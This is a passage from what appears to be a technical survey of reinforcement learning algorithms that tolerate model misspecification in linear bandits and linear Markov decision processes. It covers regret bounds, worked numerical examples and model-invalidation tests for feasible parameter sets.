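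If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent will drop few actions in the early phases. With 10 features, 1,000 actions, a million rounds and $\alpha=1/(NT)$, the threshold stays above 1 for the first seven phases, or about 6,400 plays. Elimination is also permanent, so the agent won't detect when a dropped action later becomes the best.

In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a phased method for the different goal of finding every candidate close to the best, as in early drug discovery. They also give guarantees for misspecified models and examine how knowing the misspecification level in advance changes how many samples are needed.

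### Adapting when the available actions change

Phased elimination needs a fixed set of actions, so it does not directly suit a recommender whose options depend on the user. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by running several learners with different guesses of $\varepsilon$.

Each learner predicts the rewards and then chooses an action at random, favouring those with higher predictions. In the simplest version, with $K$ actions, the probability of playing an action whose predicted reward is $g$ below the best is

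$$\frac{1}{K+\gamma g}.$$

The action with the highest prediction receives the remaining probability. A learner that assumes a larger model error uses a smaller $\gamma$, so it explores more. With ten actions, the learner chooses an action with a difference $g$ of 0.5 with probability 1.7% for $\gamma=100$ and 0.2% for $\gamma=1{,}000$. For large action sets, Foster and colleagues replace this formula with an optimisation that balances predicted reward against exploration of all feature directions.

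A million rounds require 13 learners, with guesses of $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. A master bandit algorithm picks one learner per round, gradually choosing those with higher rewards more often. A good learner can look bad at first because the master rarely picks it, so it has little data. Foster and colleagues designed the master to compensate for this, and its regret is of order $d\sqrt T\log T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$.

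Here $\varepsilon$ can be the root mean square, over all rounds, of the largest model error among the actions available in each round. If this error is 0.1 in 1% of rounds and zero otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01.

The guarantee covers the average over many runs, so an individual run could be much worse. It also requires that the sequence of available actions not depend on what the agent does. The method has no uncertainty set, so it cannot provide a floor for a robust agent. It never estimates the error $\varepsilon$ directly, and Foster and colleagues suspect that nobody can estimate it without knowing the true rewards.

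*Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) allows the reward function to change from round to round. It first assumes a known $\varepsilon$, then handles an unknown one with an extra logarithmic factor. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) proposes algorithms that need $\varepsilon$ as an input, but also mentions "agnostic" methods that do not assume a correct reward model. Those methods compete only with the best policy in a chosen class, and that policy may be poor.

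*Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) gives a guarantee for individual runs, but assumes that each round's set of available actions is drawn independently from the same distribution. It converts the problem into one with fixed actions by defining a virtual action $g(\theta)$ for each parameter $\theta$, which is the average of the actions an agent would choose if it believed $\theta$ was the true parameter.

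In the paper's example, the agent can choose between 1 and −1 in half of the rounds and can only play 1 in the others. An agent with a positive $\theta$ always plays 1, so its virtual action is 1. An agent with a negative $\theta$ plays −1 whenever it can, which is half the time, so its virtual action is the average, 0. A method for fixed actions, such as phased elimination, selects a virtual action, and the agent then plays the best available action for the corresponding $\theta$.

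If the distribution of available actions is unknown, the agent estimates the virtual actions from past rounds. Hanna and colleagues treat the estimation error as additional misspecification, which shrinks as data accumulate. With high probability, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T\log T}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\log T$ when $\varepsilon$ is unknown; if $\varepsilon$ is known, the last logarithm disappears. But the algorithm needs a grid of parameters with spacing $1/T$. With 10 features and a million rounds, the grid would have about $10^{60}$ points, so the general result bounds the regret without giving a practical algorithm.

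Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, extend this approach to available actions that follow a Markov chain, as when a robot's options depend on where it was a moment ago. They withhold each reward from the learner until the chain's current state depends little on its earlier state. If the chain's distance from its long-run distribution shrinks by 10% per round, the delay is about 140 rounds for a run of a million rounds. When the long-run distribution is unknown, the regret bound grows by a factor of about 3 in this example. The designer has to know roughly how fast the chain approaches that distribution.

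### Testing for linearity and then switching

The Robust Linear Bandit (RLB) algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues tests the linear model at the start of the run and abandons the model if it fails. The algorithm first plays $d+1$ actions $k$ times each. It fits a linear model to the rewards of the first $d$ actions and uses the resulting confidence ellipsoid to calculate an interval for the reward of the last action. It then calculates a second interval from that action's own rewards. If the two intervals overlap, it uses LinUCB for the rest of the run. Otherwise, it uses an ordinary UCB algorithm that ignores the features.

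In the example with rewards of −1 and −0.5, the linear model uses the first action's reward to predict a reward of −2 for the second. With 50 plays of each action and noise of scale 1, the 95% interval is roughly −2.6 to −1.4 for this prediction and −0.8 to −0.2 for the second action's measured reward. The intervals don't overlap, so the agent correctly abandons the model. But because the test checks the model's predictions rather than whether it ranks the actions correctly, the agent also abandons the model in the example with features 3 and 1 and rewards of 20 and 18, where LinUCB would have chosen the right action.

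Ghosh and colleagues first tried RLB on artificial problems with 1,000 actions, 20 features and $k=50$, so the test took 1,050 rounds. After the test, its regret followed LinUCB's when the rewards were linear and UCB's when they weren't. They report an error rate of 0.0001 in both cases, although 1,000 runs are too few to measure such a low rate directly. The nonlinear case was easy to detect because every action deviated from the linear model by more than 2, while the noise had a scale of 0.1.

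The Yahoo ratings, with 500 actions and 50 features, were harder. With $k=70$, RLB correctly switched to UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of high regret. With $k=10$, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, and RLB wrongly chose LinUCB. RLB therefore defaults to the linear model when it has too little data. The number of plays needed per action grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest prediction error the test must detect.

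LinUCB may have been a poor choice for these ratings even without model error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret bound is $d\sqrt T=50\sqrt T$, while UCB's is $\sqrt{NT}\approx22\sqrt T$. The experiment shows that the test can find the better algorithm, but it doesn't show how much of LinUCB's regret came from model error.

RLB usually misses an error confined to one action. If it picks 21 of 1,000 actions at random, it includes that action 2.1% of the time. Otherwise, the sampled actions fit a linear model perfectly, so the test passes and the agent uses LinUCB, which may then neglect the missed action even if it is the best. If 10% of the actions deviate, the sample includes at least one of them in about 89% of runs. RLB's guarantee therefore assumes that the deviations are widespread, so that a linear prediction of one action from $d$ others is nearly always wrong by some minimum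 amount. The agent never repeats the test, so later evidence cannot reverse its decision.

### Widening the set for dependent noise

The ellipsoid can also be too small because the noise differs from what the designer assumed. If only the noise's scale is in doubt, a larger $R$ is enough. Dependence between rounds needs a different correction, because the standard set is valid only if each round's noise averages zero given everything that came before. In advertising, for example, a user's recent browsing can affect several successive clicks.

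Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, allow dependence that fades with time. They assume that, given everything up to $h$ rounds ago, the expected noise is at most $\phi_h$ in size. For noise of scale 1, their set contains all parameters no longer than $S$ that satisfy

$$\tfrac12\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}^2\le\frac{hd}{2}\log\frac{(S+1)^2e\max(hd,\,t+h)}{hd}+2\lambda S^2+t\phi_h(S+1)+h\log\frac h\delta.$$

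Here $\hat\theta_t$ is the least-squares fit among parameters of length at most $S$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter lies in these sets in all rounds.

The factor $h$ in the first term is roughly equivalent to counting only every $h$-th observation. The faulty logger records each reading four times, so records four apart are independent and $\phi_4=0$. Setting $h=4$ roughly doubles the radius, which is the correction needed for the repeated readings.

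The term $t\phi_h(S+1)$ covers any dependence that remains after $h$ rounds. It adds to the squared radius in proportion to $t$, as a constant model error does, so the designer should choose $h$ large enough to make $\phi_h$ about $1/T$. If $\phi_h=e^{-h/10}$ and $T$ is a million, $h$ should be about 138. With 10 features, $S=\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the final radius is then about 121, compared with 12 for independent noise.

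The agent also waits $h$ rounds before using a new observation. If the dependence fades as $e^{-h/\tau}$, the regret is about $\tau$ times the usual amount, up to logarithmic factors. Abélès and colleagues point out that waiting is the opposite of the usual response to a changing parameter, which is to rely on recent data and discard old data. They leave open the problem of handling dependence and a changing parameter together.

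### Choosing a method

When the action set is fixed, a rough comparison of regret bounds can show whether the features are worth using. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ordinary UCB algorithm has the lower bound if

$$\sqrt N<d+\varepsilon\sqrt{dT}.$$

With 1,000 actions, 10 features and a million rounds, this happens once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.007. With 100,000 rounds the threshold is about 0.022, because the agent has less time to learn about each action separately. Both thresholds come from worst-case bounds, so the features can still be worth using above them.

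The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the designer knows | Method | Order of regret | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on $\varepsilon$ | LinUCB with the extra allowance | $d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ | Too high a limit causes needless exploration; too low a limit voids the guarantee |
| $\varepsilon$ unknown, fixed actions | Phased elimination | $\sqrt{dT}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ | Dropped actions never return |
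| $\varepsilon$ unknown, available actions change | Several learners under a master algorithm | $d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$, on average over runs | No uncertainty set and no guarantee for a single run |
| $\varepsilon$ unknown, available actions drawn independently | Conversion to fixed virtual actions | $d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$, with high probability | Impractical computation in general |
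| Rewards are either linear or clearly nonlinear for most actions | RLB | $(d+1)k$ for the test, then $d\sqrt T$ or $\sqrt{NT}$ | Misses isolated errors |
| Few actions, or possible large errors on single actions | UCB without features | $\sqrt{NT}$ | Must try every action |
| Linear rewards, noise dependence fades over about $\tau$ rounds | Wider ellipsoid with delayed data | $\tau d\sqrt T$ | Needs a limit on the dependence |

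## Allowing for model error in linear Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, an action affects the next state as well as the current reward, so the agent has to estimate how much reward each action will lead to later. It computes these estimates backwards from the end of the task, so a model error at one step affects the estimates for every earlier step.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study tasks that come in episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent sees a state $x$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r_h(x,a)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state $x'$ with distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid x,a)$. Let $Q_h^*(x,a)$ be the expected total reward from step $h$ onwards if the agent takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

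$$Q_h^*(x,a)=r_h(x,a)+\mathbb E_{x'}\left[V_{h+1}^*(x')\right],\qquad V_h^*(x)=\max_a Q_h^*(x,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^*=0$. Regret is now the expected total reward lost over $K$ episodes, compared with the best policy.

In a linear Markov decision process, each state and action have a known vector $\phi(x,a)$ of $d$ features, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

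$$r_h(x,a)=\langle\phi(x,a),\theta_h\rangle,\qquad P_h(\cdot\mid x,a)=\langle\phi(x,a),\mu_h(\cdot)\rangle.$$

The agent knows neither the vector $\theta_h$ nor the $d$ measures over states that make up $\mu_h$. For example, if the features are non-negative and sum to 1, an action with features $(0.7,0.3)$ leads to a state from one unknown distribution with probability 70% and from another with probability 30%. Any process with finitely many states and actions fits this form if each state–action pair has its own feature, but then the features don't help the agent generalise.

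The approximate version allows an error $\zeta$, similar to $\varepsilon$ in the bandit. Each reward may differ from its linear prediction by up to $\zeta$, and each transition distribution may differ from its linear model by up to $\zeta$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

### LSVI-UCB step by step

Jin and colleagues call their algorithm LSVI-UCB, for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before each episode, it works backwards from step $H$ to step 1:

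1. For every earlier visit to step $h$, add the reward received to the current optimistic value of the state that followed.
2. Fit these sums by regularised least squares, which gives a parameter $w_h$.
3. Set $Q_h(x,a)=\langle\phi(x,a),w_h\rangle+\beta\|\phi(x,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, capped at $H$, where $\Lambda_h$ is the data matrix for step $h$.

During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_h$ at each step. It keeps one confidence ellipsoid for each step of the episode, and the bonus in step 3 is the usual optimistic allowance. The radius $\beta$ is of order $dH$. It has to be larger than in a bandit because the agent computes the values in step 1 from the same data it uses in the regression, so the guarantee must hold for every value function the algorithm could produce.

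Model error enters in the second step. Let $V$ be the optimistic value function for the next step, which lies between 0 and $H$. The average of the sums that the agent fits is

$$r_h(x,a)+\mathbb E_{x'}[V(x')]=\Big\langle\phi(x,a),\ \theta_h+\int V\,d\mu_h\Big\rangle+e_h(x,a),\qquad |e_h(x,a)|\le\zeta+H\zeta\le 2H\zeta.$$

The factor $H$ appears because an error in a transition probability is multiplied by the value of the next state, which can be as large as $H$. With $H=20$ steps and $\zeta=0.01$, the reward contributes an error of at most 0.01, but the transitions contribute up to 0.2. Each regression then has the same bias as in the linear bandit, with $2H\zeta$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

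To allow for it, Jin and colleagues use a radius that grows with the episode number $k$:

$$\beta_k=c\left(d\sqrt\iota+\zeta\sqrt{kd}\right)H,$$

where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor and $c$ an unspecified constant. Ignoring both, the second term overtakes the first after $d/\zeta^2$ episodes. With 10 features, this takes 100,000 episodes for $\zeta=0.01$ and ten million for $\zeta=0.001$.

The larger radius doesn't fully restore optimism, because the true value function isn't exactly linear. At each step the estimate can still be too low by $4H\zeta$, and these shortfalls add up on the way back to the start:

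$$Q_h(x,a)\ge Q_h^*(x,a)-4H(H+1-h)\zeta.$$

At the first step, the shortfall is at most $4H^2\zeta$. With 20 steps and $\zeta=0.001$, that is 1.6, while the largest possible total reward is 20. A robust agent that subtracted the bonus instead of adding it would have to reduce its lower bound by a similar amount.

The errors add rather than multiply because the linear form holds approximately for every value function. Each regression adds a bounded error, and errors from later steps reach earlier steps only as averages over next states. Averaging cannot make them larger.

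With high probability, the regret over $K$ episodes is of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\zeta dH^2K,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is a permanent loss of about $\zeta dH^2$ per episode. With 10 features, 20 steps and $\zeta=0.001$, this is 4 out of a possible 20. With $\zeta=0.01$ it is 40, so the bound no longer limits anything.

Part of this loss comes from the proof. Jin and colleagues bound the accumulated bias with a factor of $\sqrt{kd}$, but the Cauchy–Schwarz step used for the bandit gives $\sqrt k$. Using that step in their proof would reduce the permanent loss to order $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$, or about 1.3 per episode for $\zeta=0.001$.

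### Weaker conditions on the error

Total variation is a demanding measure, because it counts errors in transition probabilities even when they make no difference to future reward. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, count only errors that affect values. Take any linear value function for the next step, with parameter $\theta'$, and apply the Bellman equation to it exactly. The inherent Bellman error is the largest error of the best linear fit to the result:

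$$\mathcal I=\max_h\ \sup_{\theta'}\ \inf_\theta\ \sup_{x,a}\left|\langle\phi(x,a),\theta\rangle-r_h(x,a)-\mathbb E_{x'}\Big[\max_{a'}\langle\phi(x',a'),\theta'\rangle\Big]\right|.$$

Only parameters that give values within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, count here.

Suppose three actions have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. The first and third always lead to the left room, and the second to the right room. A linear model would make the second action's transition probabilities the average of the other two actions' probabilities, so the best linear fit has an error of $\zeta=\tfrac12$. But if the two rooms have the same features and give the same rewards from then on, every linear value function gives them equal value. The error in the transition probabilities then has no effect, and if the rewards are linear, the inherent Bellman error is zero.

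LSVI-UCB does not work under this weaker condition, because its bonus is not linear in the features. Zanette and colleagues warn that errors could then grow by a factor of $\sqrt d$ at every step, or $10^{10}$ in total for 10 features and 20 steps. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, shifts the parameters instead of adding a bonus, so every value function stays linear. It searches all the ellipsoids together for the combination of parameters that predicts the highest value in the first state.

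ELEANOR adds $\sqrt k\,\mathcal I$ to the radius and has regret of order $dH\sqrt K+\sqrt d\,H\mathcal IK$, for values between −1 and 1. Zanette and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better under their condition. However, they have no efficient way to do the search, and the algorithm requires $\mathcal I$ as an input.

Both conditions require a small error in every state. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) requires only a small average error over the states that a policy visits. An error of 0.5 in a state that a policy reaches 1% of the time contributes only 0.005 to that average. However, another policy that goes straight to that state has a large average error.

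Li and Yang's method keeps a set of functions around the one that best fits the data, with a radius that allows for both noise and model error. The agent then follows the most favourable function in the set. Because the error can be large in some states, the agent's estimates are no longer optimistic everywhere. Li and Yang show that the estimates are still nearly optimistic on average over the states that the best policy visits, which is enough for a regret bound of order $\sqrt K+\zeta K$, multiplied by a polynomial in $d$ and $H$. Here $\zeta$ is the average error and $d$ measures the complexity of the function class, which need not be linear. A second version works without knowing $\zeta$.

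Earlier algorithms that improve a policy directly also have this kind of robustness, but they need fresh data to evaluate each new policy. According to Li and Yang, the number of samples the best of them needs grows with the inverse cube of the desired accuracy, compared with the inverse square for their own method. They also cite a 2023 result showing that LSVI-UCB itself can tolerate errors that are small only on average.

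### When the size of the error is unknown

LSVI-UCB needs the value of $\zeta$ to set its radius. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement and reduces the permanent loss to order $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ per episode.

They first explain the idea for a bandit. Suppose an agent explores whenever its uncertainty about some available action exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The ideal threshold is close to the model error. A much higher threshold makes the agent stop learning too early, while a much lower one makes it spend many rounds seeking more precision than the model allows.

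An agent that doesn't know the size of the model error can use the thresholds $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18$ and so on. At level $l$, with threshold $2^{-l}$, it discards only actions that are clearly more than $2^{-l}$ worse than the best. At fine levels, the remaining actions are nearly equally good, so exploring too much loses little reward. Level $l$ requires about $4^l$ rounds of exploration, each losing about $2^{-l}$, for a total loss of about $2^l$. With a million rounds, ten levels are enough, and the last loses about 1,000.

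The version for Markov decision processes runs this procedure at each step and passes the values backwards, as LSVI-UCB does. Vial and colleagues also let the designer set an error tolerance. If the tolerance doesn't depend on the length of the run, the memory and the computation per episode stop growing. The permanent loss then depends on the larger of the tolerance and the model error.

In *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) add a check for signs of model error. At level $l$, the agent computes an interval for the value of the current state, extending $3\cdot2^{-l}$ to either side of its estimate. If this interval doesn't overlap the intersection of the intervals from earlier levels, the agent stops refining, uses the policy from the previous level and leaves the new observation out of its regression data.

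For example, an estimate of 5 at level 3 gives an interval from 4.63 to 5.38. If the estimate at level 4 is 5.6, its interval runs from 5.41 to 5.79. The two intervals do not overlap, so either the model is wrong or the noise was unusually large. If the model is exactly linear, then with high probability the check never fails. If the error is small, the check can fail only at fine levels, by which time the agent has discarded the clearly bad actions.

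Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best action in the same state. Zhang and colleagues prove that if $\zeta$ is below about $\Delta/(\sqrt d\,H^2)$, the total regret is at most of order $d^3H^5/\Delta$, however many episodes the agent plays. The agent doesn't need to know $\zeta$ or $\Delta$.

Proving this is harder than for a bandit, where every wrong choice loses at least $\Delta$. In a Markov decision process, a policy might choose wrongly in just one state, which it reaches once in 1,000 episodes. With $\Delta=0.1$, the average loss per episode could be only 0.0001, so the agent could keep such a policy for a long time. The proof therefore counts the wrong choices that the agent actually makes and shows that the expected loss cannot be much larger than the total loss from those choices.

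The constant is very large. With 10 features, 20 steps and $\Delta=0.1$, the bound is about $3\times10^{10}$, which is more than an agent could lose in a billion episodes. The condition also requires $\zeta$ to be below about 0.00008. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and in the remaining runs the loss can keep growing.

### How much error makes learning infeasible

The guarantees above depend on how the error is measured as well as how small it is. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that weaker conditions can make learning impractical. When the total reward is scaled to at most 1 and the values of all policies are linear up to an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, finding a good policy can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$.

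The reason is the same as in the bandit with 1,000 nearly perpendicular feature vectors, but here the number of options grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose each episode has 20 choices between two actions, so there are about a million possible endings, and only one ending has a reward of 1. With about 440 features, a linear function can fit all the rewards and the values at earlier steps to within 0.5, yet an agent has to try about half a million endings on average to find the reward. Knowing where each action leads does not help, because only the location of the reward is unknown.

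The construction needs more features when the error is smaller. It needs about 11,000 to fit the rewards to within 0.1, so a designer with that error and only a few hundred features does not face this particular problem.

Du, Kakade and colleagues prove a similar result when rewards and transition probabilities are nearly linear. Their result is compatible with the guarantee for LSVI-UCB because they bound the error for each next state separately, while $\zeta$ bounds the total variation error. With 1,000 possible next states, errors of 0.001 in each probability can add up to 0.5 in total variation. A designer who checks predicted probabilities one at a time can therefore seriously underestimate $\zeta$.

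Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, note that if a linear function of $d$ features fits the values to within $\varepsilon$, finding a policy whose loss is also of order $\varepsilon$ can take a number of samples exponential in $d$. They cite a result by Lattimore and colleagues that a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is feasible if the agent has a simulator that can start from any state. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a loss of about 0.1 is therefore feasible, but one close to 0.01 may not be.

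This changes when the problem is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of the $d$ features matter at each step, even if the agent doesn't know which ones. Du, Yang and Wang give an algorithm for this case whose loss is about $2H\varepsilon$ plus a sampling error, and which needs a number of samples polynomial in $d$ for fixed $k$. They assume only that the optimal values $Q^*$ are nearly linear, and again scale the total reward to at most 1.

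Their algorithm keeps a separate list of candidate parameters for each step. It repeatedly picks the most optimistic candidates, collects data with the resulting policy, and removes any candidate whose predictions disagree with the rewards and the values at the next step. An agent that instead solved the last step as a bandit, then the second-to-last, and so on, could double its error at each step unless it tried most of the actions. Over 10 steps, this would multiply the error by about 1,000. They prove that estimating the rewards of all actions to within less than $2\varepsilon$ can require trying at least 90% of them.

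The factor $H$ in the loss is nearly unavoidable. Suppose each step offers two actions, with rewards $\varepsilon$ and 0. Predictions accurate to within $\varepsilon$ can fail to distinguish them, so an agent without data can lose a constant fraction of $H\varepsilon$. Du, Yang and Wang extend this argument to agents that collect data by hiding each reward behind a block of $T$ choices. Reducing the loss to order $H\varepsilon/T$ then takes a number of samples exponential in $T$.

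A polynomial number of samples can still be far too many. With $k=2$, 100 features, 10 steps and both precision settings at 0.01, the bound is about $2\times10^{15}$ samples before logarithmic factors. Even with that many samples, the guarantee allows a loss of $0.6+20\varepsilon$ out of a possible 1.

### Errors that vanish near good policies

The gap-adjusted condition for bandits allows large errors on poor actions but none on the best one. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues extend it to linear Markov decision processes by comparing whole policies. The model error for a policy may be at most $\rho$ times the gap between its total reward and that of the best policy. If the best policy earns 20 and $\rho=0.01$, the error can be up to 0.02 for a policy that earns 18. The model must be exact for the best policy but can be quite wrong in states that only poor policies reach.

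As in the bandit case, they treat model error as tampering, whose total $C$ over the run is at most $\rho$ times the regret $R$. If an algorithm that tolerates tampering with rewards and transitions has regret $R\le A+BC$, then

$$R\le A+B\rho R,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad R\le\frac{A}{1-B\rho}\quad\text{if }B\rho<1.$$

When $B\rho=\tfrac12$, model error at most doubles the bound and causes no permanent loss per episode. For linear bandits, $B$ is of order $d$, so with 10 features $\rho$ must be below about 0.1. In a Markov decision process, $B$ also depends on the number of steps.

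Liu, Tajdini and colleagues describe this as the first result of its kind in reinforcement learning. They also point out that the general argument does not give the best possible dependence on $\rho$; the specialised algorithm that does works only for bandits.

### Whether the features are worth using

The table gives the error at which each bound allows a permanent loss of 5% of the largest possible total reward, for 10 features and 20 steps. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

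| Method | Measure of error | Permanent loss per episode | Error for a 5% loss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $\zeta$ in every state | $\zeta dH^2$ | 0.00025 | Must know $\zeta$ |
| Vial and colleagues | $\zeta$ in every state | $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ | 0.0008 | More complicated algorithm |
| ELEANOR | $\mathcal I$, values between −1 and 1 | $\sqrt d\,H\mathcal I$ | 0.0008 | No efficient computation |
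| Li and Yang | Average $\zeta$ | $\zeta$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $H$ | Depends on the polynomial | Average must be small for the relevant policies |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\zeta$ in every state | None if $\zeta\lesssim\Delta/(\sqrt d\,H^2)$ | Not applicable; limit is 0.00008 for $\Delta=0.1$ | Very large constant |
| Du, Yang and Wang | Largest error in $Q^*$, total reward at most 1 | $2H\varepsilon$ | 0.00125 | Only for sparse parameters; very many samples |

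Few designers could show that their model is this accurate. But these figures come from worst-case bounds, so an agent can choose well despite much larger errors, as in the bandit examples.

The alternative is to ignore the features and learn about each state–action pair separately, which removes this kind of model error. Jin and colleagues quote a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3NK}$ for the best such methods, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The average loss per episode falls below the permanent loss $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ after about

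$$K=\frac{N}{\zeta^2dH}$$

episodes. With 10,000 pairs, 10 features, 20 steps and $\zeta=0.001$, that is 50 million episodes. With a million pairs it is five billion, so the features may be worth using for the whole life of the system.

For shorter runs, the sampling term matters more. For LSVI-UCB this term is $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, which is smaller than $\sqrt{H^3NK}$ only if there are more than $d^3H$ pairs, or 20,000 in this example. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, reduce it to about $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which lowers the threshold to $d^2$, or 100 pairs. Their method gives less weight to noisier observations and uses a smaller bonus, but its guarantee is for exactly linear processes. The proof in their first version failed because of a flaw in the construction of the optimistic value function, which they replaced with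 one by other researchers.

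## Testing the model by checking whether any parameter still fits

An agent with a feasible parameter set can test its assumptions by checking whether the set is empty. If it is, the true parameter was outside the initial set, the true parameter changed, or the noise exceeded its bound. Control engineers call this test "model invalidation".

### The test as a linear program

Suppose each reading is $y_s=\langle x_s,\theta\rangle+w_s$, where the agent knows $x_s$ and assumes that the noise $w_s$ is at most $\bar w$ in size. The initial set is a polytope, a region with flat faces, which the agent can write as a list of linear inequalities $A_0\theta\le b_0$. Each reading adds two more inequalities, so the agent has to find out whether any $\theta$ satisfies

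$$-\bar w\le y_s-\langle x_s,\theta\rangle\le\bar w\quad(s=1,\dots,t),\qquad A_0\theta\le b_0.$$

This is a linear feasibility problem, which standard software solves quickly. With 24 parameters and 1,000 readings, there are 2,000 inequalities plus those of the initial set. A slightly different program gives more information:

$$\gamma_t=\min_{\theta,\gamma}\ \gamma\quad\text{subject to}\quad |y_s-\langle x_s,\theta\rangle|\le\gamma\ \ (s=1,\dots,t),\quad A_0\theta\le b_0.$$

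Here $\gamma_t$ is the smallest noise bound for which some parameter fits all the readings. The feasible parameter set is empty exactly when $\gamma_t>\bar w$.

The idea comes from robust control, where designers need a model and limits on its errors. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, pointed out that the usual methods for fitting models attributed all discrepancies to noise, whereas robust controllers also had to allow for errors in the model's dynamics. They asked whether a model with stated limits on the noise and on these errors could have produced the measured data exactly. Their method uses measurements at separate frequencies and looks for the smallest noise and the smallest model error that would explain the data. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, used the sequence of measurements directly and reduced the question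 to convex feasibility problems or linear programs.

### Four readings

Suppose each reading equals $\theta$ plus noise of at most 0.5. The true $\theta$ is 1.0 for the first two readings and then moves to 1.4.

| Reading | True $\theta$ | Values that fit this reading | Set after this reading | $\gamma_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.7 | [0.7, 1.7] | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.1 | [0.7, 1.1] | 0.3 |
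| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 | [1.0, 1.1] | 0.45 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 to 2.4 | Empty | 0.65 |

The set stops containing the true $\theta$ as soon as $\theta$ moves, but the error doesn't show at the third reading. That reading narrows the set from a width of 0.4 to 0.1, so the agent becomes more confident in a set that is wrong. The set becomes empty only at the fourth reading, because the reading of 0.6 requires $\theta$ to be at most 1.1 and the reading of 1.9 requires it to be at least 1.4.

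With a single parameter, the set is empty exactly when the largest and smallest readings differ by more than twice the noise bound. After the move to 1.4, only a reading above 1.6 empties the set. If the noise is uniform, the readings now range from 0.9 to 1.9, so each one has a 30% chance of doing so. The agent waits 3.3 readings on average, and the set is still non-empty after ten in about 3% of runs.

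The chance per reading is the distance from the true $\theta$ to the set, 0.3, divided by the width of the noise range, 1. If $\theta$ had moved only to 1.15, just outside the set, the chance would be 5% and the average wait would be 20 readings.

### A small change that stopped a controller

In *Adaptive model predictive control for linear time-varying systems*, Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2019) show what can happen when a controller relies on a set that becomes empty. They simulated a mass on a spring with a damper, controlled by an earlier algorithm designed for systems that don't change. The algorithm models the output as a weighted sum of the last 24 inputs. It keeps every combination of weights that satisfies all the constraints, and chooses inputs that keep the output between −6 and 6 for all of those combinations.

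The damping had fallen gradually from 1.0 to 0.97 by step 42, when the output left the range that the set allowed. The set became empty at the next step, and the controller then failed because it had no models left to plan with.

The problem arose because the algorithm required a single set of weights to fit all the readings since the start, and no such weights existed. The noise assumptions were not to blame. The algorithm assumed limits of 0.2 on the disturbance and 0.15 on the measurement noise, while the true limits were 0.15 and 0.1, so it tolerated a total discrepancy of 0.35 when the true limit was 0.25. The initial set also contained the correct weights for every value that the damping could take.

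Slower change would only have delayed the failure. Tanaskovic and colleagues note that even very slow variation eventually makes the past data inconsistent, because old constraints are never removed. The failure depends on how far the parameter has moved since the agent took its oldest readings, and a slow drift can cover any distance given enough time.

The example with one parameter shows how quickly this happens. Suppose $\theta$ rises by $v=0.001$ per reading and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. A reading taken $k$ steps ago excludes the current $\theta$ if its noise was within $0.001k$ of the lower limit, which has probability $0.001k$. The probability that the set still contains the truth after $t$ readings is therefore

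$$\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}(1-vk)\approx e^{-vt^2/2}.$$

On average, the set stops containing the true $\theta$ after about $\sqrt{\pi/(2v)}$ readings, or 40 in this case. After that, $\theta$ moves 0.001 further from the set with each reading, and the chance that a reading empties the set also grows by 0.001 each time. The wait for the alarm therefore has the same distribution as the time it took the set to exclude $\theta$, and averages about another 40 readings. By the time the set is empty, $\theta$ has typically risen by only 0.08, less than a tenth of the noise range.

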